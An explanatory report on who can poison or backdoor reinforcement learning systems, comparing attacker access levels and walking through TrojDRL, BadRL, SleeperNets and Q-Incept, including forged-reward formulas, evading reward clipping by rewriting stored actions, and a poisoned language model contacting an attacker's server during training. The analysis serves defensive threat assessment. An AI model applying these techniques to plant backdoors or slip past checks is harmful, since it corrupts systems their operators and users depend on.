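# Who can influence a learning system while it trains: judging attackers' access in trading, robotics, vehicles and systems that learn from users

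## How a system learns from experience, and what access to its training means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards actions that scored higher. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list backgammon, Go, stratospheric balloons and tokamaks (experimental fusion reactors) among the things such programs have learned to play or control.

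Anyone who can alter the experiences a program learns from can influence what it learns. Most published research on this weakness assumes an intruder who already has access to the training process. In many deployments, people influence the system in more ordinary ways. Other traders move the price that a trading program sees, pedestrians step in front of a delivery robot, and users click or don't. We can learn little about what these people could do from studies of intruders alone.

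### The learning loop

At each step, the learner receives an *observation* of its surroundings and picks an *action*. One step later, it receives a new observation and a *reward*, a number it learns to maximise. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the learner uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A *training record* is one stored step, consisting of an observation, an action and a reward. The *learning loop* is the cycle in which the learner acts, records what followed and updates itself from the records.

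*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, gives the example of a robot arm that moves objects. The actions are voltages to the joint motors, and the observations are joint angles and velocities. The reward is +1 for each object placed, minus a small penalty for jerky movement. The chapter counts whatever the learner cannot change at will as part of the environment, including the motors, the sensors and the calculation of the reward. This definition suits a security reviewer well because it separates the actions, which start with the learner, from the observations and rewards, which reach it through hardware, networks and other people.

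The usual mathematical description is the *Markov decision process*. It has one central formula:

p(s′, r | s, a) = the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given state s and action a

The textbook's can-collecting robot shows how to read the notation. If the robot keeps searching for cans when its battery is low, it may run flat and have to be rescued and recharged, which gives a reward of −3. If the risk is one in ten, then p(high battery, −3 | low battery, search) = 0.1. An outsider who drains the battery faster raises that probability while the draining lasts. The robot learns only from outcomes, so it will come to rate searching on a low battery as worse than it really is. Attack papers usually write the same problem as a list of parts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, gives it as ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩: states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function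 and discount factor.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The standard theory also assumes that the probabilities are fixed. Behdin and colleagues object that they rarely stay fixed once a system is in use, because seasons change, hardware ages and the system's own actions alter its surroundings. A defender therefore cannot take a change in how the world responds as proof that somebody is interfering. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π∗s*, add that a learner's own exploration keeps changing the mix of its training data. Defences that look for a shift in the data therefore work poorly for such learners, though they work tolerably for image classifiers.

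A learner should care about more than the next reward, so the quantity it maximises is the *return*, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step counts as 0.81, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10. The *value* of an action in some state is the expected return from taking it and following the policy afterwards. The learner has to estimate these values from its records.

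### One update, with numbers

Many learning methods correct their estimates by a rule of this form:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (target − old estimate)

Suppose the estimate for an action is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the task ends after this step, so the target is just the reward. A reward of 1 raises the estimate by 0.05, to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. If an attacker falsifies the reward as −1, the estimate instead falls by 0.15, to 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.5) = 0.35.

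A single false record usually has little lasting effect. Each later accurate update closes a tenth of the gap between the estimates with and without the false record, so a gap of 0.2 falls to about 0.07 after ten updates. But if one reward in five keeps arriving as −1 when it should be 1, the estimate hovers around 0.6 instead of 1, and another action with a true value of 0.7 looks like the better choice.

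An attacker can distort learning without changing the reward, because in the middle of a task the target also includes the estimated value of the next state. Q-learning, one of the oldest and most common methods, sets the target to the reward plus γ times the highest estimated value available in the next state. If the reward is 0, that highest value is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, the target is 0.72 and the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.522. If an outsider makes the next state look like one worth nothing, the target drops to 0 and the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.45 instead, even though the reward was correct.

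Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when they led to a better return than expected. They either don't estimate values or use them only to compare returns against. False records harm this training by distorting the return. As Behzadan and Munir describe, deep Q-networks keep past records in a replay memory and train on random batches from it, so one bad record can be used in many updates. Policy-gradient methods typically discard a batch of experience after using it.

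### Where the experience comes from

A learner can collect its training records live in the real setting, take them from stored logs, or generate them by practising in a simulator. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes all three as ordinary sources for reinforcement learning, and a single product may use several in turn. The source determines who could have interfered with the training, and when.

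*Offline* learning, which means learning from stored logs, suits settings where experiments are expensive or unethical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions hospitals, which cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose, and a firm that wants to derive a better pricing rule from ten years of transaction logs. No outsider can affect a fixed log while training runs, but outsiders helped produce the data in it. The firm's log, for example, records its customers' purchases. Someone who wanted to bias the result would have had to act before training began, without seeing how the learner responded.

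Robotics relies mainly on simulators. According to *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), engineers usually measure the robot, build a model of it, train the policy in simulation and then put it on the hardware with no further training. Outsiders have little access during training unless they supplied the simulator. The same paper describes a second stage in which engineers compare real runs with simulated ones and refine the model, so anything that disturbed the real runs can affect the model at that point.

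Live learning is the most exposed arrangement and, so far, the less common one. Behdin and colleagues report that most deployed systems follow a "train-then-fix" pattern, with exceptions such as a code-completion tool and a ride-matching service. They argue that any system that still receives a usable reward after deployment should keep learning from it. This is reasonable on performance grounds, but it gives the people who generate the reward, by accepting a suggestion or completing a ride, a permanent way to influence what the system learns.

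A *frozen policy* no longer updates, so an outsider can deceive it but cannot change what it has learned. Reviewers should ask how long it stays frozen. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes detectors that monitor industrial plants for attacks. Because the plant's signals drift, operators often retrain these detectors on data from normal operation. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later misses the real attack. These detectors are not reinforcement learners, but any policy that is retrained on a schedule is vulnerable in the same way.

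### What an attacker may want

*Poisoning* means altering what a system learns from to change what it learns. The crudest aim is to make the system bad at its job. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance figures usually reveal it because the damage is large. If the system learns while in use, however, its owner may discover the poisoning only after it has done harm.

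A more ambitious attacker wants the learner to adopt one particular policy. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works out when an attacker can do this while keeping the total size of its changes to the rewards small. The attacker sees every step and can replace the reward. The efficient method is to falsify the reward only when the learner does something other than what the attacker wants. As the learner adopts the attacker's policy, fewer changes are needed, so their total size grows more slowly than the number of training episodes.

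This works for some tasks but not others. Actions share features, so if a rival action resembles a mixture of things the chosen policy also does, the attacker cannot make the rival action look bad without affecting the chosen policy too. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show how to separate the two kinds of task by solving a convex optimisation problem. In the resistant tasks, the amount of tampering the attack requires keeps rising in proportion to the length of training, even against a standard learner with no special defences. The proof covers only tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in some set of features. The researchers also tried the test on approximations of messier benchmark tasks, where it still separated the easy targets from the hard ones, but they offer no guarantee there.

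A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in training that appears only when a chosen signal, the *trigger*, is present. The attacker in *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) wants the trained system to take a chosen action whenever the trigger appears and to perform as well as a clean system at all other times. Performance figures therefore do little to reveal a backdoor. The *attack success rate* is how often the system takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is shown. The *poisoning rate* is the share of training steps that the attacker alters, and *SleeperNets* reports successful attacks with rates below 0.05%. Someone must also show the system the trigger after deployment, and NIST observes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the inputs after deployment.

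Deceiving a frozen policy is different from poisoning one that is still learning, but news reports and even papers confuse the two. *TrojanTO* (2025) cites a well-known case in which researchers built opponents that beat a superhuman Go program by exploiting weaknesses it already had. Behzadan and Munir describe their own experiment, in which rearranging obstacles on a road steered a self-driving policy off its intended path. That policy had also finished training. If it had still been learning, the same obstacles could have poisoned it, with effects that lasted after somebody cleared the road. It therefore helps to check first whether the policy in an alarming demonstration was updating at the time.

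### Read access, write access and memory-level access

*Read access* is the ability to see a quantity, and *write access* is the ability to change it. People often have one without the other. For example, anyone can read a public share price, but few can move it far. The security terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe a third property, the attacker's knowledge of the system, which NIST treats separately. A white-box attacker may know every weight in the network and still be unable to alter one training record.

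*Memory-level access* is the ability to read or edit training records on the machine that trains the learner. Rathbun and colleagues explicitly assume that their attacker has broken into that machine, whether a server or a desktop. The attacker lets the learner finish an episode, reads the complete record, chooses which steps to alter, and calculates the reward to write into each. A pedestrian or a rival trader cannot edit observations that have already been recorded.

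Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fox in the Henhouse* that attacks in this literature often assume so much read and write access that the attacker would hardly need to attack. This seems right as a warning against treating such results as forecasts for ordinary deployments, but it goes a little far, since a backdoor planted during a brief break-in could keep working after the attacker loses access.

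*Indirect influence* means changing what enters the training records without accessing the training machine. In an example from Behzadan and Munir, a vehicle's reward depends on its distance from the destination, as measured by GPS. Someone who broadcasts false GPS signals changes the reward, and the vehicle can learn to navigate wrongly. The training machine stores a reward computed from a false position, even though nobody has changed the reward formula or edited a record. In effect, the attacker has write access to the reward without any memory-level access.

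An outsider usually has less access than that. NIST describes "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker supplies an example but someone else labels it, as when a criminal submits a file to a malware database and antivirus software classifies it. Similarly, an outsider might be able to put an object in front of a robot's camera while the operator's formula still computes the reward. Outsiders also tend to control something that affects the recorded data, rather than the data itself. A trader, for example, chooses an order, but the price that reaches the learner also reflects everyone else's orders.

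Even so, evidence suggests that restricted access can be enough. Liu and colleagues trained learners against a ready-made opponent from an outside supplier. The opponent only made legal moves, but they still planted backdoors with a peak success rate above 90%. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) studies an attacker who plants a backdoor at an earlier stage of a language model's training and has no direct access to the reinforcement learning data, reward function or training loop. In both cases the victim brings the attacker's product into its own training, which learning on a street or in a market does not obviously require.

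Judging a deployment therefore means working out what an attacker without memory-level access can still change, and what those changes would achieve. The degree of control does not determine the effect. An attacker might completely control a sensor that the policy hardly depends on. Moving a price by a fraction of a per cent, however, could change a trading system's decision when its estimates of the value of buying and selling are nearly equal.

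## Tracing which parts of the training data outsiders can affect

An assessment starts with the path that information takes from the world to the learner's next update. A reviewer can trace that path with four questions, in this order:

1. Does the system update after release, and how often?
2. Where does the operator compute the reward, and from what measurements?
3. Who can change those measurements, or the observations and actions stored with them?
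4. What filtering, delay and sampling lie between an event and an update?

This order saves work because, if the system never updates after release, the reviewer can skip tracing live learning and examine the data and software that shaped the policy before release.

### When the system updates

*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, sorts the targets of published attacks partly by how they update, because this determines whether tampering with training can take effect immediately. Some systems update very often. The robot in *Picking a Conveyor Clean by an Autonomously Learning Robot* (2015) retrained after every 100 attempts to pick up an object and, in another run, every ten seconds. Anyone who disturbed its picks could have seen the effect within the same session.

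Amazon's warehouse robots learn in larger steps. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on past picks to predict whether a suction grip will hold, so that the robots can try the most promising grips first. The model is a predictor rather than a reinforcement learning policy, but it learns through much the same loop, in which the robots act, the system logs the results, and engineers train the next model on the logs.

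Li and colleagues report that retraining on more recent data raised the model's score on one test set from 0.725 to 0.755, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The data's recency may not explain the gain, since the newer dataset was also much larger, and the gain did not appear on a second test set. Still, results like this give operators a reason to retrain, so a reviewer should ask about plans for retraining as well as the current schedule.

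A common error is to treat a policy that has finished learning as if it were still learning. Demontis and colleagues list 14 attacks on automated driving, and only three poison training. The other 11 cause a fully trained policy to make mistakes, for example through patterns painted on the road to make a car leave its lane. Such paint could change what a car learns only if the manufacturer later trained on drives recorded at that spot.

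### Where the reward comes from

The reward often comes from a different source than the observations. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that MuJoCo and PyBullet, two common robotics simulators, receive an action and return the next state, while the user's own code computes the reward. A malicious simulator developer therefore can't see or edit the reward. But the user's code may well use the state that the simulator returned, so a reviewer needs to list everything that goes into the reward formula, as well as everyone who can edit it.

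Sometimes the score comes from another model. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) trained a model to adjust the position of a grip before the robot tries it. They took 1,000 real picks, shifted each one at random many times, and used an existing success predictor to score the original and shifted versions, which gave them 27,977 training examples. The predictor had itself learned from production logs, so anyone who had distorted those logs could have influenced both models.

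The trace has to continue until it reaches a physical measurement or a person's judgement. In Amazon's case, it ends at a perception system that detects whether the package reached the waiting mobile robot.

### Who can change each measurement

Behzadan and Munir divide the attack surface, the places where an attacker can act on a learner, into five parts. Their examples involve a self-driving vehicle.

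- **Environment.** The attacker changes the surroundings, for instance by moving obstacles on a road. This takes physical presence and no access to any computer. The resulting training record is accurate, because the obstacle really was there, so checking the log for falsified entries will find nothing.
- **Sensors.** The attacker corrupts what the vehicle measures, for instance by repeatedly blinding its cameras with a laser. This takes equipment, a line of sight and some sense of timing.
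- **Reward signal.** The attacker has to reach something that the reward depends on. In the case of the false GPS signals described earlier, that means having a transmitter within range.
- **Experience memory.** This is memory-level access. The attacker has to exploit a physical or software weakness, either during training or between sessions.
- **Actuator.** The attacker interferes with the hardware that carries out actions, which takes access to the vehicle or its control signals. The log then pairs the action that the policy chose with the result of a different one. If the policy orders a gentle left turn and the tampered steering turns sharply into a kerb, the learner will rate gentle left turns as worse than they are.

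An attacker who controls one part of the training data rarely controls the others. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) makes this point about mobile robots that combine a camera with laser range-finding. The attacker in the paper can alter camera images in a small share of the training data, but cannot alter the other sensors' readings or the reward.

Behzadan and Munir also distinguish *injection*, which adds records, from *modification*, which changes real ones. They suggest manipulating the environment as a way to inject records. Most outsiders can only cause events, so they can add records to the log but can't delete or rewrite those that everyone else generates.

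Outsiders can affect training data by changing the sources it comes from, so checking only who can open the training database will miss much of their influence. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. About 72% said that third parties could not access their training data, and only 6.6% said that it was public. But these answers concern the finished dataset. Among those who called their data inaccessible, at least two in five took some of it from public sources, and one in ten took more than three-quarters of it from such sources. The survey covered AI in general, so the percentages may not hold for reinforcement learning, but data stored privately can come from outside sources there too.

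### What lies between an event and an update

Training code often *clips* rewards, replacing any value outside a permitted range with the nearest limit. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) examines how clipping affects earlier backdoor attacks, including *SleeperNets*. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, those attacks set rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. Clipping turns these into 1 and 0, which may not be enough to make the attacker's action look best.

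Clipping rewards doesn't stop every attack, though. The same researchers designed one that keeps every reward within the permitted range and instead changes which action is recorded as having produced a good result. It had a 100% attack success rate in several test environments but needs memory-level access. An outsider who causes a real failure doesn't need to evade clipping, because the failure produces an ordinary low reward.

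Sampling matters at least as much. Li and colleagues describe a fleet that handles up to five million packages a day, but their main training set held only about 395,000 picks, less than a tenth of what the fleet can handle in a day. They also oversampled failures, which made up 15% of the training set but under 6% of the picks in the test sets. This suggests that a failed pick was roughly three times as likely as a successful one to be used for training.

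Most logged events are never used in an update, which weakens an outsider's influence. But an outsider who can cause the kind of event that engineers oversample has more influence than a count of log entries would suggest. The conveyor robot from 2015, by contrast, retrained on all its attempts from the beginning, so a disturbed pick stayed in its training data for good, though later picks diluted it.

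Delay mainly affects what the attacker can find out. If a system retrains weekly, an attacker who tries something on Monday has to wait days to see whether it worked, and by then the same update includes thousands of other events.

### Levels of access

The table groups possible attackers by what they can read and write, and lists what they would still need to know. The entries describe typical cases, and a particular deployment may give someone more or less access.

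| Access level | Can read | Can write | Still needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-level | Complete stored episodes: observations, actions and rewards | Any of these, before the update | Which altered values will survive clipping and other checks |
| Supplier of a simulator | Actions sent to the simulator and the states it returns | Returned states, and which action the simulator carries out | A trigger that will also work outside the simulator |
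| Supplier of a policy | Everything before delivery, usually nothing afterwards | The policy that the buyer starts from | Whether and how the buyer will train it further |
| Supplier of data | Its own contribution | Part of the observations, and sometimes the actions or rewards | What else the buyer trains on, and how the buyer selects records |
| Participant | The shared surroundings and what others visibly do | Its own actions, and through them other parties' results | How the learner's reward depends on those actions |
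| Party who can only add to observations | Whatever part of the current situation is visible | Extra details that affect neither events nor rewards | How a learner of this kind responds to such details over a whole training run |

Two attackers who can alter the same data may have different information when they alter it. Rathbun and colleagues note that an attacker using a malicious simulator has to decide at every step, without knowing what will happen next, whereas the *SleeperNets* attacker alters episodes after they have finished.

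A supplier's access usually ends at delivery. *PNAct* (2025) considers a user who outsources training or downloads a finished policy, then deploys it directly or trains it further. The supplier can plant anything before delivery but doesn't observe what the user does afterward. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* describes an exception. If a language model's training environment allows outgoing network connections, a poisoned model can contact the attacker's server during training. This leaks information about the training environment, and the server can send back replies meant to influence the model. A reviewer should therefore trace network connections as well as data files.

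Participants can change the training data by changing how they behave. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls another agent acting alongside the learner. The attacker needs no access to the learner's training process, as long as the learner adapts well to whatever the other agent does. But the attacker cannot make the learner adopt every target policy, and the researchers prove that deciding whether a given one is reachable is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

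Reviewers who consider only write access tend to overlook how much an attacker must know. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023) study an attacker who can only append extra details to what the learner observes. The attacker can't hide existing details, change events or rewards, or see the learner's actions, but still damaged learning in simple control tasks. To work out what to append, the researchers trained more than eight million simulated learners on a pole-balancing task. This took two hours on four graphics processors, so computing power was not a major obstacle. Outside a laboratory, it would be harder to get a faithful copy of the task to practise on.

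Conversely, an attacker who knows little may still be able to do a lot. The attacker in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) need not know which learning algorithm the victim uses. But it sits between the environment and the learner and can rewrite both the reward and the next state, which is far more than a customer or passer-by can do.

### A warehouse robot retrained every week

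In a hypothetical parcel depot, a robot arm uses an overhead camera to choose where to grip each parcel, then moves it from a belt to a tray. The reward is 1 if a second camera detects the parcel on the tray and 0 otherwise. Every Sunday, the firm retrains the policy on the past week's logs.

The policy is frozen from Monday to Saturday. A sender who prints a confusing pattern on a box can make the robot fail a pick on Tuesday, but the policy will be the same on Wednesday. The pattern can affect what the robot learns only if the failed pick enters Sunday's training set.

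The reward depends on whether the parcel arrives and whether the tray camera detects it. The sender can influence whether it arrives. Li and colleagues mention that the weight distribution inside a package, which their model can't observe, may affect a pick. A sender could pack boxes that look ordinary but tip when the arm lifts them. The log would record each failure correctly, but the learner would wrongly attribute it to the grip or the look of the box.

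A floor worker can change the reward without a password by covering the tray camera, so that successful picks earn 0. The contractor who maintains the suction cups can also affect the data, because worn cups cause failures with no cause recorded in the log. Li and colleagues traced a sizeable share of their own failed picks to factors like this, so the depot should expect many innocent failures that look like sabotage.

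Now suppose the depot logs 200,000 picks a week, of which 10,000 fail. The firm trains on all the failures and 30,000 of the successes. The sender ships 200 badly balanced boxes, and half of the picks fail (ignoring repeat attempts). All 100 failures enter the training set, along with about 16 of the 100 successes. The sender accounts for 0.1% of the log, but about 0.3% of the training set and 1% of its failures.

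That share is higher than the 0.05% reported for *SleeperNets*, but the figures aren't comparable because the *SleeperNets* attacker had memory-level access. The sender doesn't know which boxes failed, how the firm samples its logs, or whether this robot handled the boxes. Whether 0.3% could change a decision also depends on how close the policy's options are, which is a separate calculation.

The floor worker has more influence. Covering the tray camera for one hour causes about 1,130 successful picks to be recorded as failures. All of them enter the training set, where they make up almost 3% of the records and a tenth of the failures. But the firm can remove all of these false records by discarding any hour in which every pick fails. That filter would not catch the sender's failures, because they are spread across the week.

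## What attacks that edit training records take for granted

The sender and the floor worker at the parcel depot could only cause events, which the depot's equipment then recorded. In the best-known backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning, the attacker rewrites the records themselves. The papers on these attacks report success rates near 100% from altering a tiny share of steps, and people often quote these figures without mentioning the access the attacker needed. A reviewer who sees such a figure should first work out what the attacker could read and write.

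### Finding the access assumption in a paper

Most attack papers have a "threat model" section that describes what the attacker knows and can do. The pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of the attack, is often more revealing. If the attacker's steps change an observation, action or reward, the attacker needs write access to it. The attacker must also be able to read or estimate every quantity used in the attack's calculations. The appendix may add details, such as how the researchers inserted the trigger.

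In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) call their attack black-box, and so more realistic, because the attacker knows neither the learning algorithm nor the workings of the environment. In the pseudocode, however, the attacker has memory-level access: it reads each round of the learner's experience, calculates a change to the rewards and writes the new values into the replay memory before the learner trains on them. The attacker also starts from a normal policy produced by standard training, which presumably requires a copy of the task. With this access, the attack reduced the performance of a simulated one-legged robot by up to 82% when the trigger was present and by only about 2% when it was absent.

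Claims that an attack is practical need similar care. *TooBadRL* (2025) presents a way to choose when to insert a trigger, which parts of the observation to change and what values to write there. The paper cites the triggers' resistance to common defences as evidence of "operational feasibility in practical deployment scenarios". That resistance helps an attacker who can already write to the observations, but it doesn't show how anyone would gain that access.

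### Deciding during the episode or after it

In the *SleeperNets* paper, Rathbun and colleagues sort attacks by when the attacker makes decisions. In an *inner-loop* attack, the attacker sees each observation before the learner does and immediately decides whether to add the trigger. The learner then acts, and the attacker replaces the reward without knowing how the episode will end. In an *outer-loop* attack, such as *SleeperNets*, the attacker waits for the episode to finish and then edits the stored record before the next update.

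In an outer-loop attack, the trigger exists only in the training record. The learner does not see it while acting, so someone watching the episode would notice nothing odd.

Rathbun and colleagues argue that both kinds of attack need the same access to the training process. This is true of an intruder on the training machine, who can carry out either, but not of someone who controls only the training environment and can't change an episode after it is stored.

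### TrojDRL and BadRL use fixed rewards

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) were the first to demonstrate a backdoor in deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks). They trained policies on six Atari video games, with a 3×3-pixel patch in a corner of the screen as the trigger. On altered steps, the learner received a reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for any other.

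The attacker altered 20,000 of 80 million training steps, a poisoning rate of 0.025%. The trained policies then took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. In Breakout, a bat-and-ball game, policies with a targeted backdoor lasted about 25 steps on average with the patch on screen before losing a life, compared with about 720 for a clean policy.

Kiourti and colleagues tested two attackers. The strong attacker represents a company hired to train the policy, and can edit observations, rewards and actions. It forces the target action on half of the altered steps and a different action on the other half, so the learner receives both the reward and the penalty. The weak attacker represents someone who built the training environment or tampered with it. It can't change actions, so it has to wait for the learner to choose the target action.

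Later work was less successful with more complicated behaviour. TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, tried to extend the idea to several learners acting together and to policies that turn harmful after a period of good behaviour. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes mixed results in both cases.

In 2024, Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL*, reduced the number of altered steps by choosing those where the target action would do the most damage. They define the attack value of a state as

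attack value = Q\*(s, best action) − Q\*(s, target action)

where Q\* is the return from taking an action and then playing as well as possible. If the best action is worth 8 and the target action 3, the attack value is 5. The attacker alters a step only if its attack value ranks near the top of those seen so far. The forged reward is plus or minus the smallest positive reward that the task normally gives, and the stronger version of the attack also overrides actions.

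Cui and colleagues also tune the trigger so that learning the backdoor changes the network's weights in much the same direction as learning the game. With 0.002% to 0.003% of steps altered, their attack had a 100% success rate in all four games they tried. In the same comparison, TrojDRL's success rate ranged from 16% in Space Invaders to 99% in Pong.

The attacker needs much more knowledge to achieve the lower poisoning rate. To estimate Q\*, the attacker needs unlimited use of a simulator of the clean task. Cui and colleagues suggest that someone attacking a self-driving system could collect driving data in similar areas. That would supply realistic observations, but Q\* also depends on the reward formula, which a manufacturer need not publish. Rathbun and colleagues add that tuning the trigger requires access to the gradients of the learner's policy network, which measure how its outputs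 respond to small changes. Cui and colleagues still describe the attack as black-box, because the attacker doesn't know which learning algorithm the victim uses.

### SleeperNets adjusts the reward to the situation

A fixed bonus can fail in two ways. It may be too small to outweigh what the learner expects to gain later from a different action. It may also be large enough to distort ordinary behaviour, for example by leading the learner to take a longer route to collect more bonuses. The owner might then notice the drop in performance. Rathbun and colleagues prove with two small examples that no fixed bonus avoids both problems in every task.

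SleeperNets instead uses a *dynamic* reward, which depends on the value of what comes next. In a state that contains the trigger, the rule is

forged reward = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The first term is 1 if the learner took the target action a⁺ and 0 otherwise. The second is the discounted value of the next state. The learner adds this value back when it computes the return, so the second term cancels out and only the 1 or 0 remains.

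Suppose γ is 0.99, the target action leads to a state worth 10, and another action leads to a state worth 50. The forged rewards are 1 − 9.9 = −8.9 for the target action and 0 − 49.5 = −49.5 for the other. Adding the discounted value of the next state to each reward gives totals of 1 and 0. The target action's total is higher by exactly 1, however bad its real consequences are.

The attacker also corrects the step just before the trigger appears:

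forged reward = true reward − γV(state with trigger) + γV(same state without trigger)

This removes any reason for the learner to seek out or avoid the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy under the altered rewards always takes the target action when the trigger is present and remains optimal for the original task when the trigger is absent. The proof assumes that the learner finds this best policy, which real training only approximates.

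The attacker doesn't know the true values, so it estimates them by adding up the discounted rewards that followed in the finished episode. The attack works in the outer loop because it needs the episode to be finished. The attacker also needs the learner's discount factor, or a good guess at it. The practical version has two more settings, which control the size of the bonus and how much of the estimated future reward the attacker subtracts.

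The table gives the attack success rates from the *SleeperNets* experiments, along with how well the SleeperNets policies performed without the trigger.

| Task | Maximum poisoning rate | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL | SleeperNets performance without trigger, relative to a clean policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge (driving) | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% |
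| Trade BTC (Bitcoin trading) | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% |
| Car Racing (video game) | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% |
| Breakout (video game) | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Q\*bert (video game) | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% |

These are averages over three training runs, using the best settings found for each attack. TrojDRL ran without overriding actions and BadRL ran without its tuned trigger, so the low BadRL scores don't apply to the full attack. Rathbun and colleagues did give TrojDRL large rewards. On Highway Merge they raised its bonus and penalty to 40, and it still reached only 57.2%.

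The paper's headline poisoning rate of less than 0.05% also needs qualifying, because the maximum was ten times that in three of the six tasks. In a separate test on Highway Merge, SleeperNets succeeded 95.1% of the time when it could poison up to 0.25% of steps, but only 1.1% of the time when the limit was 0.1%.

In the easier tasks, the poisoning rate fell as low as 0.001% for Breakout and 0.0006% for Bitcoin trading, because the attacker stopped altering records whenever the attack success rate had reached 100%. In an outer-loop attack, the learner never acts on a trigger during its episodes, so the attacker apparently has to measure success by showing triggers to the half-trained policy and observing what it does. Reaching the lowest poisoning rates therefore seems to require access to the policy as well as to the records.

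The Bitcoin result is the easiest to misread. The learner observes daily prices and trading volumes, and the target action is to bet everything on a fall in the price. The trigger is an extra column in the learner's input, set to 1 on altered steps and 0 on all others. An attacker cannot add this column to someone else's data by trading, however large the trades.

Rathbun and colleagues deliberately left the prices unchanged. If the trigger had been a price change, betting on a fall might really have become the best decision, and the result would no longer have demonstrated a backdoor. But a market participant can influence the learner only through prices, volumes and the resulting profits. The experiment assumes an attacker who has infiltrated the training machine and can write both the extra column and the reward, so it gives no evidence about what a market participant could achieve. Even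 that attacker may do limited harm with one false signal, since the learner can reverse its position the next day.

### When rewards have an upper limit

SleeperNets sometimes has to write extreme rewards. In their later paper on Q-Incept, Rathbun and colleagues use a small example to show what happens when the training code doesn't allow such rewards.

A learner has two possible actions at the start. One leads to a state called "Prosper", which pays 1 on every later step forever. The other, which is the attacker's target, ends the episode with nothing. The first action is worth

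γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99, this is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99.

All honest rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1. If the training code enforces that range, the attacker can at best write 1 for the target action and 0 for the other. The learner then compares 1 with 0 + 99 and chooses to prosper. Altering more starting steps doesn't help, because each one gives the same comparison. Overriding the learner's actions to force the target action more often doesn't help either, because it only gives the learner a more accurate estimate of an action worth 1.

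Without the limit, a fixed bonus and penalty would each have to exceed 49.5 to close the gap. SleeperNets would write −99 for the action that leads to Prosper. A simple check for values outside the range 0 to 1 would catch either attack.

Q-Incept gets around the limit by changing the stored action. Suppose the learner chose the action that leads to Prosper. After the episode, the attacker adds the trigger to the stored starting observation, replaces the stored action with the target action and sets the reward to 1, which is within the permitted range. The attacker leaves Prosper as the next state. From this record, the learner calculates that the target action is worth 1 + 99 = 100 when the trigger is present, more than the 99 for the action that really leads to Prosper.

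The attacker also alters steps where the learner took an action other than the target action and the outcome was poor. It adds the trigger to these steps and records the lowest reward seen so far, which makes the alternatives to the target action look worse. In most of the tests, the attacker changed the action in about half of the steps it altered.

Q-Incept takes more access than SleeperNets because the attacker must be able to rewrite stored actions. It also assumes that nobody compares those actions with an independent log, such as the commands that a robot's motors received. A Q-Incept record can pair an action with the consequences of a different one. TrojDRL's strong attacker instead changes an action before it is carried out, so the record still matches what happened.

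The attacker also has to find the steps worth altering, so it trains its own value-estimating network on the learner's experience. This requires reading that experience throughout training and doing extra computation. On one test machine, training ran at 1,038 simulation steps a second under SleeperNets and 730 under Q-Incept, a slowdown that an operator might notice.

When learners had a replay memory, records altered early lost some of their effect as the policy changed. Rathbun and colleagues therefore altered records after the learner had drawn them from memory for an update. An attacker would need access to the update routine to do this, or would otherwise have to keep track of every altered record and revise it over time.

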